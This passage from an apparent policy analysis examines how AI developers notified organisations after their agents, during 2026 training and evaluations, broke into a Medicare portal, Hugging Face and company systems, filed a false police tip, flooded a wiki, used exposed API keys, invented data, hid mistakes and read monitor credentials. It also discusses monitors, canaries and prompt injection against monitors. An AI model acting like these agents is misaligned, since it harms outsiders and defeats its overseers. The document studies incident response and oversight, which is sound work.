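| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, by both | Anthropic |
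| Anthropic: a fourth intrusion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 19 September, by Anthropic | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Late July at the latest | Unknown | August, by Meta | Unclear; a testing company told Meta |

Five of the eight rows have no date for the notice, so comparisons can easily mislead. TechRadar's contributor lists the roughly four months Google took to confirm its case next to the 84 days usually given for the Medicare case, but the first figure runs to a public statement and the second to a notice. The three companies in Google's case may have known for weeks by the time of that statement.

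In all three dated cases, most of the delay in telling the affected organisation came before the operator noticed anything. That took about 9 days for Hugging Face, 54 for the Medicare portal and 72 for the Philadelphia police. The time between noticing and telling varied more. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, when the two companies were already in touch. Anthropic took 9 days to tell the police, and OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal.

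### The Medicare portal

TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that in June, as part of an evaluation, OpenAI asked an internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got past the portal's restrictions, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

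In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* builds a timeline from them. With its times, all in Australian Eastern Standard Time, the four delays look like this:

| Stage | Start | End | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | 4 to 5 am, 19 June | By 12 August | About 54 days |
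| Attributing and deciding | 12 August | 2.42 am, 10 September | About 29 days |
| Finding a reader | 2.42 am, 10 September | 2.12 pm, 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| Services Australia's own checks | 2.12 pm, 11 September | 6 pm, 15 September | About 4 days |

The government's figure of 84 days runs from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email, but the true interval was just under 83 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, which may be the same day in American time.

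Nearly two thirds of the delay passed before OpenAI detected the intrusion. It found the intrusion only because it was reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident, so the delay might otherwise have been much longer.

The next 29 days are harder to divide. Attribution probably took little of that time, since the evidence came from OpenAI's own records and pointed to a named government service. Most of it presumably went on investigating and deciding what to say. OpenAI says it meant to finish investigating before sending a full account, and it now accepts that it should have shared its early findings (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). The published dates don't show when anyone at OpenAI first proposed telling Australia, or who decided to wait.

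OpenAI then sent its email to a poor address, a public inbox for people who find weaknesses in Services Australia's systems. The agency's *Report a cyber security system risk* tells readers not to use that page to report cyber-attacks and sends them to a form run by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted it was prone to hoaxes. Yet Services Australia also has a security operations centre that works around the clock.

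The wording may also have delayed the response. The email opened with "a security vulnerability" and mentioned the intrusion second. Staff read it on a Friday afternoon and started checking on the Monday whether the vulnerability was real, which is the normal response to such a tip. They confirmed it on the Tuesday, rated the impact as low, told the ASD at 5.26 pm and took the portal offline about half an hour later. If the email had opened with the fact that an OpenAI agent had been inside the server, they might well have started by securing the logs.

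Under a typical 90-day retention period, a log entry from 19 June would have expired on 17 September, only a week after the email arrived. Services Australia was still reviewing logs on 18 September to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described, so at least some of its records had survived.

Word also spread slowly within the government. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Earlier that month Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the intrusion, though it is unclear whether Altman knew of it by then. Bot Mutiny dates Services Australia's first request to OpenAI for details to 22 September. But according to the tabled documents, the ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian staff on the 16th and Services Australia held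 several discussions with the company on the 19th. The contact on the 22nd was therefore probably the first full call with the security team in San Francisco.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and began with an apology. Members asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon answered that staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts, which he conceded was "not good enough", as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. His answer explains why OpenAI used a security inbox, but not why four weeks passed first.

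Kwon also promised that from then on OpenAI would notify affected parties at once, even before it fully understood what had happened, and then send regular updates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* adds that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. As evidence of the change, Kwon said OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours to another intrusion the week before, because an alarm now sounds when a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. This is encouraging, but only OpenAI has described it. Kwon said the company would support mandatory disclosure of incidents.

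Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified at the same hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for intrusions into Australian government websites and found none.

### Tests that reached real companies

The intrusions at Anthropic, Google and Meta all came from evaluations run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers. Models in these evaluations could reach the live internet. Irregular says it told all the developers concerned in late July.

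Anthropic began its own search after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company went through about 141,000 evaluation runs and found three in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. According to TechRadar's contributor, the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet.

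One model also published a malicious software package, which a security vendor's system and 14 others installed. More people therefore had systems to check than the figure of three organisations suggests, and it is unclear whether Anthropic told the owners of all 15. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* says none of the three organisations had noticed anything themselves, whereas State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) says two had not. Either way, most of them depended on Anthropic to tell them. Anthropic published its account within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, which is fast for a review of that size.

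Google's case dates from May. In one test, its Gemini model had to get information from an invented company. A real company had the same name, and the model guessed a password to get into its service. In two other instances, searches for the name led the model to public repositories holding other companies' credentials, which it used to enter more systems. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had stopped in all three instances and that "we ensured the three entities were made aware", according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google also told the authorities, but it has not said when it notified them or the three entities.

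The public learned of the intrusions only on 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them and Google confirmed them. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). This is a weak reason, since the model stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems. It also applies only to public disclosure. The companies needed to know that their credentials were publicly visible, however well the checks had worked.

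Much less is known about Meta's incident. In August Meta said that it involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). That describes the method, but an affected company would care more about what the model did in its system. It is still unknown when the intrusion happened, whom it affected and when Meta told them.

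### A false tip and a flooded wiki

An agent can also cause trouble through public web pages. On 18 July, an Anthropic agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The agent filled in the site's form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description in the area at the time. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* explains that the agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

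The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes a police statement that called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Most of that delay was a failure of monitoring. The nine days between discovery and notification are harder to excuse, because the record of the run should have contained the text of the tip and the name of the site.

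Anthropic's report of 9 October also covered other cases, some on federal, state and local government websites. It described agents that submitted forms they should not have, used basic software flaws to run commands, or got around restrictions on public data. Anthropic did not name the organisations, because some had asked it not to, but said it had notified each agency involved. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. All were incomplete, so the department did not process them.

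The recipient of a false form has almost no way to recognise it as an agent's work. The server's log shows an ordinary visit to a public page, and security software has nothing to flag. The police depended on Anthropic to notify them even more than Services Australia depended on OpenAI.

With the German wiki, by contrast, the affected party noticed first. DSEwiki, a site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. From 24 May, agents taking part in timed research tasks at OpenAI posted there roughly 17,000 times, mainly to pass each other answers and sources. A moderator spotted the traffic in June and started deleting pages, and the agents put up backups. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that someone apparently browsed the site from OpenAI's network in San Francisco on 21 June, and that the editing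 stopped the next day. The timing strongly suggests that people at OpenAI knew about the activity by then.

The public learned of it on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the deleted pages, which they had rebuilt from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI confirmed its role the next day. It said it had treated the episode as research into misalignment, which it normally describes in publications, and not as a security incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

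It is unknown whether OpenAI ever contacted the moderator. The moderator already knew about the posts, but a short message in June would still have been useful because the moderator had no reliable way to find out whom to ask to stop the damage. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which many companies use. Some of the agents used names like "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody can choose such a name.

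### Why OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations

OpenAI soon found many smaller cases when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs. On 25 September, it said it had notified dozens of organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) put the number at more than 100 by 26 September.

Three kinds of conduct led to a notice, as MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* sets out:

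- an agent may have bypassed a security control
- an agent made an online service harder to reach or use
- an agent's misaligned behaviour harmed a third party's website or service in some other way

In practice this covered agents that used credentials exposed on public pages, inserted commands into websites, or reached parts of a system not meant for visitors. It also covered what OpenAI calls "agent spam", posts that alter a site's content and that someone then has to clean up, such as when an agent uses a wiki page as a message board.

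OpenAI also notified organisations when it could not establish whether they had meant certain information to be public. This lowers the threshold for notification considerably, which is sensible because when an agent finds a file through an unusual address, only the site's owner knows whether it was meant to be public.

A notice therefore did not imply damage. OpenAI said it wanted to give each organisation the specific facts and let it decide whether and when to go public. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that OpenAI told the BBC it expected some recipients to conclude that the information was public anyway or the contact was harmless, and others to find a design fault or a vulnerability they wanted to fix. OpenAI generally withheld recipients' names.

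In one of the milder cases, agents collected public information from two US Securities and Exchange Commission sites. OpenAI said they had used no credentials, entered no accounts, changed nothing and reached nothing private. But agents later posted some of the commission's data on another website, which OpenAI had not intended. At the Census Bureau, agents accessed public data through tools meant for software developers. Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found a crude, unsuccessful attack on a Department of Education site, apparently by OpenAI's agents. The department said its checks had found no effect on the site or its databases.

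Some notices may concern data that belongs to a third party. OpenAI found at least 53 incidents in which an agent had taken an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company accepted that this did not cover sending it to strangers. It was working to have the images removed. A website that has received one of these images needs to know which file to delete, even if the site's security is sound.

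### When to send the first notice

The Australian government and the Philadelphia police both objected to how long they had to wait to be told, and by October OpenAI had come to agree with them. US officials said on 9 October that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The remaining dispute is over how sure an operator should be before it sends a notice, and which conduct is serious enough to warrant one.

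Early notice lets the recipient close the way in before others use it. From 12 August to 10 September, OpenAI knew of a working route into a government server, but the server's owner didn't. Anyone else who found the route could have used it. The credentials that Gemini found were in public repositories in May, and strangers could still use them in late July, when Irregular told Google, unless the owners had already noticed. Early notice also helps preserve evidence, as the near miss with the 90-day period shows.

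Waiting achieved little in the Medicare case, although the usual argument for it is that a complete account is more useful than a half-finished one and less likely to be wrong. After four more weeks of work, OpenAI sent five paragraphs and an offer to supply evidence later. It then kept adding to its account of what its models had done on Australian systems, including that an agent had used crafted queries to infer hidden details of the database behind a fire history service in New South Wales. Services Australia also had to validate the vulnerability itself, which it could have done in August while OpenAI continued investigating.

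Another argument is that a notice may harm an investigation, which is sound when the notice could reach a culprit. If a company's employee had deliberately sent an agent into its server, for example, the police might reasonably ask the operator to delay the notice. In the cases above, however, a notice could hardly have harmed an investigation, because the culprit was an agent and most of the evidence about its conduct was in the operator's own files.

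Publicising an incident is a separate matter from notifying the affected organisations. On 18 September, the chief information security officer of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the intrusion without mutual agreement, and some of the organisations that Anthropic notified asked it not to name them. Such requests are decent reasons to delay public disclosure, especially while a vulnerability is still open. They give an operator no reason to delay notification, because the organisations making them already know about the incident.

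False alarms are the best argument for a high threshold. From the recipient's side, the test for pausing a run, p > C / L, works for notices too. Here p is the probability that the agent did something the recipient must act on, L is the harm that an early warning would prevent and C is the cost of checking. With invented figures of $200,000 for L and $1,000 for C, the operator should notify at any probability above 0.5%. But a notice also costs the operator something, in lawyers' time and bad press. If the operator puts this cost at K = $50,000 and adds it to the sum, the threshold becomes

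(C + K) / L = 51,000 / 200,000 = 25.5%

Even an operator that counts the recipient's losses as fully as its own in this calculation will stay silent in many cases where the recipient would have wanted to be told. This is a good reason not to leave the threshold to the operator's judgement at the time of the incident.

False alarms are also less of a burden in notification than in monitoring. The same small team has to check all of a developer's false alerts, whereas 100 notices sent to 100 organisations give each organisation one thing to check. The burden could grow if a government with hundreds of websites received notices from several developers every week.

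In several cases the operator's own way of classifying the event decided what outsiders heard. OpenAI filed the wiki under research, and its staff saw the Medicare intrusion as a technical matter. Google considered that its safeguards had worked. A criterion that looks only at what the agent did to somebody else's system would avoid this. For example, an operator could send a first notice within 48 hours of discovering that an agent had

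- used a credential that nobody had issued to it
- got past an access restriction
- changed, posted or submitted something without permission
- slowed or disabled a service

Notices about odd but harmless-looking contact with public data could wait for a weekly batch. Under this rule, Services Australia, the three companies in Google's case, the Philadelphia police and the wiki's moderator would have received a quick notice. The Securities and Exchange Commission's notice would probably have been assigned to the batch until OpenAI found the reposted data. The item on submissions is the hardest to apply, because agents routinely fill in forms and most sites invite strangers to do so. Limiting it to false information and to forms that the user had no reason to send would exclude most newsletter sign-ups.

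The rule does not address detection. If Anthropic had told the police within two days of discovering the tip, the police would still have waited 74 days instead of 81.

### What a useful notice contains

Suppose that the consultancy in the freight case notices the download on 21 September, a week after it happened. Its first message to the freight company could be as short as this:

> An AI agent run by our company logged in to your file server on 14 September 2026 at 14:02:17 UTC, from the address given below. It used a password it had found on a public code-sharing page, for the employee account named below. It downloaded one file, a 2 MB price list, and put some of the figures into an internal report. We have found no sign that it changed anything, but we have not yet checked our other agents. We ask that you change the password, have the public page removed, and keep your server logs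 from 1 September onwards. We have locked our copy of the file and will delete it when you tell us to. We will write again by 25 September, even if we have nothing new. You can check that this message is genuine by calling the number on our website and asking for the security officer on duty, who has the reference for run 7.

The first sentence states that an agent entered the system, so staff who read nothing else will know that the message reports an intrusion rather than a weakness.

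An engineer can use the time, address and account to find the entry in the server's log within minutes. The company can identify what it has lost from the file's name and size, and a hash would let it confirm the exact version. If the agent had left something behind, like the test file on the Medicare server, the notice should give its full path. TechRadar's contributor advises recipients to look for new connected apps, published packages, changes to code and notes meant for other agents. That search is much shorter if the operator supplies a list of everything the agent wrote.

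The operator makes these requests because it cannot do these things itself. As the same contributor points out, under the US agencies' October practices a laboratory should revoke only the credentials under its own control. Revoking anything in the freight company's systems is up to the freight company.

An operator can safely write early if it states what it has not yet checked. If the consultancy later finds that a second agent used the same password, it can say so on 25 September without retracting anything. The message should not include the password, and technical details of an open vulnerability are better sent through a secure channel once the recipient has replied.

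Recipients need a way to check the message, because a stranger's email that announces an intrusion and asks for urgent action looks a lot like a scam. A public phone number is a simple way to provide this, but calling the recipient's security team would be better. If an organisation publishes separate contacts for reporting weaknesses and attacks, the operator should use the one for attacks. If nobody answers within a day, the national cybersecurity agency can often find the right person, as the ASD did in the other direction when it arranged the call between Services Australia and San Francisco.

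Companies can make themselves easier to reach by publishing a security contact and checking its messages at weekends too. The email about the Medicare portal went unread until Friday afternoon, and nobody began validating the report until Monday.

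## Voluntary rules for incidents, September to November 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had flooded the German wiki and said it would draw up criteria for making such cases public. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. On 16 October, three US agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents that agents cause during training and evaluation. Both documents are voluntary, but only the agencies ask operators to routinely tell the organisation whose system an agent entered.

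### What OpenAI publishes, and when

OpenAI defines "misalignment" as behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. It plans to report only examples that give useful evidence about how misalignment arises, what form it takes, and where safeguards work or fail. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These criteria leave a lot to judgement, and OpenAI hopes to develop more objective ones with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

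A case begins when an employee flags it. Any employee can do so and ask for publication, but technical staff decide, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* points out. Investigators establish what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. They then put the case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

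| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex; may include notifying third parties or a broader safety review | None |

If the deadline runs from the employee's flag, the report on a case flagged on 16 September would be due by 24 September on the fastest track and by 2 October on the middle one. The first six reports took much longer, and the oldest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months earlier. OpenAI admitted that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report or add them to the documentation for a new model. It now intends to publish even when it has not fully solved the problem.

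Each report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and how it will respond. In one of the first six, a user asked a routine question about earnings in a Californian county. The model searched public code repositories for exposed API keys, which are passwords for software, and used one without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up. In another case, from April 2026, agents had to complete a workbook using only local files. They struggled to share these files, so one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link.

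OpenAI warned that the six reports do not show how often its models misbehave. It also said they were not a full account of the cases it knew about and did not reflect the full range of severity, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

### Why security rules did not fit

OpenAI said it had kept quiet about the wiki because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

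Security teams mostly look for people who get into systems or data without permission. The wiki accepted edits from strangers, so the agents did not need to break in. Two of the September cases resemble a break-in even less. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model also wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes from the user, for example by inventing missing historical data. No system outside OpenAI needed repair, but an auditor who relied on one of these summaries could badly misunderstand the run.

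OpenAI also changed its mind about the Hugging Face intrusion. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue, because the agents had compromised a platform. The company later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and it now regards security incidents as one possible result of misalignment. This seems right, so one event may need both a security response and a misalignment report.

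The distinction is a weak reason for staying silent about the wiki, though. The US government's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of acceptable use policies as well as threats to a system's integrity. For the wiki's owner, the flood of unwanted posts would arguably qualify.

The new framework still leaves room for the argument that the behaviour was already known. If OpenAI gives priority to what is new, a second flooded wiki will rank low because the first one is public. This is sensible for research, since a twentieth report of the same behaviour adds little and may bury a more important one, but the second wiki's moderator has just as much to clean up. A novelty test also rewards delay, because a case that would have been new in May may be familiar by September. OpenAI could partly address this by publishing a running count of repeat cases, which would also show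 outsiders whether a known behaviour was becoming more common.

### Disclosure without a promise to notify

OpenAI's framework commits it to disclosure but not to notification. The framework says a large investigation may include contact with third parties, but large investigations are the one track without a target date. That track is meant for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on it, according to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. OpenAI has therefore set no time limit for the cases in which outsiders most need to hear quickly.

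An unpatched vulnerability, or a recipient's wish to stay anonymous, can justify delaying publication but not delaying a private notice to the recipient. OpenAI could have set a short deadline for the private notice and left the publication date open.

The case of the exposed API key shows how a public report can leave an affected party uninformed. The key's owner had exposed it, presumably by mistake, and is unlikely to recognise it in a description of a question about a Californian county. Unless OpenAI also contacted the owner, the key may still work.

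OpenAI soon did more than the framework required. It sent dozens of notices in September, and in October Kwon promised immediate notice. Both help affected parties more than the framework does. But the notices resulted from a review of old runs, and Kwon, an executive, made the promise while testifying under pressure. It would be much easier to hold the company to the promise if the framework included it, with a deadline in hours.

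OpenAI publishes an incident only if an employee flags it and senior colleagues agree. The company's record gives some reason to doubt this process. NDTV notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* includes a statement by David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and has resigned. He argued that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and examine the companies' culture.

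An outside check would reduce this dependence on culture. For example, a regulator could see the list of flagged cases that OpenAI decided not to publish. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. This reporting could provide such a check if it also covers the unpublished cases.

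### OpenAI's other incident rules

OpenAI has two other public documents that might apply when an agent enters a stranger's system. One, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its section on incidents covers the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff judge an incident's severity, investigate its cause and impact, and check whether any law requires a report. If so, OpenAI reports to the authorities by the legal deadline. Staff also consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". That is the only wording in the section that could lead to a notice.

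The governance framework concentrates on very large harms, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its category of "loss of control" includes evading the developer's control, as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Entering a computer without permission is not on that list, although an agent that escapes its sandbox to do so has probably evaded control. The processes for assessing and reducing these risks apply to OpenAI's released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

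OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers weaknesses that the company and its agents find in other people's software. A security engineer reviews each finding before OpenAI sends it privately to the vendor or maintainer, usually through the recipient's own reporting channel. OpenAI normally waits for the recipient's consent before going public and does not commit to a strict publication date. It makes exceptions when, for instance, attackers are already using the weakness or the vendor does not respond.

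The policy suits cases like the flaw in Artifactory that OpenAI reported to JFrog in July. It is a poor model for reporting an intrusion because checking everything first, though it saves a vendor work, delays a victim's response. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal nevertheless followed the pattern of a vulnerability report.

| OpenAI document | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Who decides |
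| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment framework | Behaviour that gives useful evidence, especially if new | The public | 6 or 12 business days; none for large investigations | Senior safety and alignment staff |
| Frontier Governance Framework | An incident that a law makes reportable | Public authorities | Set by the law | Staff applying the response plan |
| Vulnerability policy | A confirmed weakness in someone else's software | The vendor or maintainer | None | A security engineer reviews; a programme manager coordinates |

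If one of OpenAI's agents had logged in to the freight company's server with the password from the public page and copied one price list, OpenAI could have followed all three documents without ever contacting the company. The case would have low priority under the misalignment framework because using an exposed credential is known behaviour. Copying one price list is far less serious than the harms in the governance framework. The software had no flaw, so there would be no vendor to tell. If the agent had instead exploited a flaw in the server's software, OpenAI would have written to the software's maker, and the freight company might have heard nothing until a patch arrived.

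Other large developers covered by the same laws presumably have similar governance frameworks, but their conduct on voluntary disclosure is easier to compare than their policies. OpenAI said in September that no industry-wide framework set explicit standards for disclosing misalignment, and The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. Companies have applied different tests for what to disclose. Google saw no need for an announcement because its safeguards had worked, while Anthropic's October report included a spam tip and incomplete visa forms. Anthropic's threshold is more useful to outsiders because it lets them judge for themselves which cases are trivial.

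### What counts as a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses a broader idea of an incident than a security team normally would. It defines a control incident as "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to set a task's scope or ensure human oversight. The actions need not have affected an outsider.

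A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May, weeks before anyone entered Hugging Face's servers, was at least a near-miss and probably a control incident.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both. A control incident need not involve hacking. For example, an agent might make an unauthorised payment, contact outsiders without permission or move machinery in a way it should not. The flooded wiki easily fits the definition of a control incident, so an operator using that definition could not have dismissed the episode for lack of a break-in.

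The word "significant" is vague. The agencies say some practices may apply only to more severe incidents and ask operators to set up severity scores, but they leave a common scale for future work. Until one exists, two operators could disagree about whether the same login is an incident.

### Ten practices and one summer

The practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting. They match the failures of summer 2026 closely:

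| Practice | One thing it asks of operators | What happened at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Technical controls | Limit agents to intended channels of communication | Agents turned a package service into a message board |
| 2. Readiness | Set criteria for incidents and near-misses | On-call staff let the run of 27 June continue |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch agents' reasoning as well as their actions | No monitor read the reasoning in the evaluations |
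| 4. Securing monitors | Keep agents away from monitoring systems | Agents read credentials for a monitoring tool |
| 5. Evidence | Keep time-stamped records of tool calls | Outside reviewers received approximate times |
| 6. Shutdown | Pause similar agents | A version of the research model was still active on 29 July |
| 7. Recovery | Test containment before restarting | Agents were back on the internet about a day after the restart |
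| 8. Affected parties | Notify them, even if they were not the final target | OpenAI was still notifying other services' users on 28 July |
| 9. Government | Report to the authorities | Hugging Face went to the police before OpenAI knew of its role |
| 10. The public | Share details as early as feasible | OpenAI announced its role a day after telling Hugging Face |

The agencies evidently learned from these cases, which makes the list practical but may also make it better suited to similar intrusions than to other kinds of incidents.

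Under the advice on preparation, operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so a control is inadequate if it works only while the agent overlooks a mistake. They should route any network access through a monitored gateway, preferably with a strict list of permitted destinations. Before starting or resuming a run, they should assess the risk, and senior leaders should be satisfied with it. One assessment can cover several runs, which keeps the work manageable but could allow a risky run to proceed under an assessment written for less risky ones.

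### Watching agents and protecting the monitors

An operator has to define an agent's security boundary and permitted actions before monitoring it. The consultancy in the freight case might write down "public sources only, no logins", and a monitor could then check each tool call against that rule. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that operators then watch the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, using both fixed rules and real-time monitors.

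The agencies also recommend canaries, which are items planted where no agent should go. A canary can be a fake password in a restricted folder, where any attempt to use it shows that something has crossed the boundary. Canaries avoid much of the false-alarm problem because harmless work almost never touches them. In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million trajectories were bad. If canaries catch 30 of those and harmless agents trip them once in a million trajectories, staff receive about 40 alerts, of which three in four are real. The monitor in that example produced more than 10,000 alerts, with fewer than 1 in 100 real. These rates are invented. The canaries would also miss 70 bad trajectories, so they can only supplement a monitor.

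A monitor can itself be attacked. If it is a language model, it takes everything the agent writes as input, so a sentence in a tool call could work as an instruction to ignore what follows. The agencies therefore advise operators to assume that the text a monitor reads may contain exploits, and to have both people and AI systems try to defeat the monitor before relying on it.

This advice is in tension with the advice to monitor reasoning. Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from its auto-mode classifier so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a call. But without the reasoning, a monitor might not have understood what OpenAI's agents were doing in July. An operator can follow both pieces of advice by using a classifier that blocks dangerous calls without reading the reasoning, and a separate monitor that reads everything and alerts staff.

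The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. To apply this policy, an operator must first notice the failure, which OpenAI did not do when it lost audit logs in February.

### Keeping evidence and restarting

After an incident, operators should preserve as much as the investigation needs of the following:

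- the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and intermediate versions from training
- the environments in which the agents worked
- sandbox and network logs
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected

The logs should be tamper-resistant, timestamped and detailed enough for an investigator to reconstruct the agent's trajectory, including its reasoning. Including rejected calls is useful because they show what an agent tried to do, and some harnesses discard them. Preserving the weights lets investigators rerun the model to test explanations of its behaviour. But this is of little use to outside investigators who cannot run the model, and the reviewers from METR and Redwood Research could not.

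People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one under investigation should cross-check them. The same reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run some of the agents in the intrusion. To avoid using Sol, OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read confidential transcripts, or run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

Keeping all of this may conflict with other duties. For example, an operator that promises its customers to delete everything after 30 days can't also promise an investigator the full trajectory. The lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to reconcile the evidence practice with their retention schedules, privacy rules and data minimisation commitments before an incident happens.

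The agencies go further than OpenAI did in August on stopping agents. They recommend shutting down affected trajectories automatically and pausing similar agents, whereas OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Automatic shutdown would interrupt much harmless work if an ordinary monitor triggered it, so it probably makes most sense for triggers with few false alarms, such as canaries.

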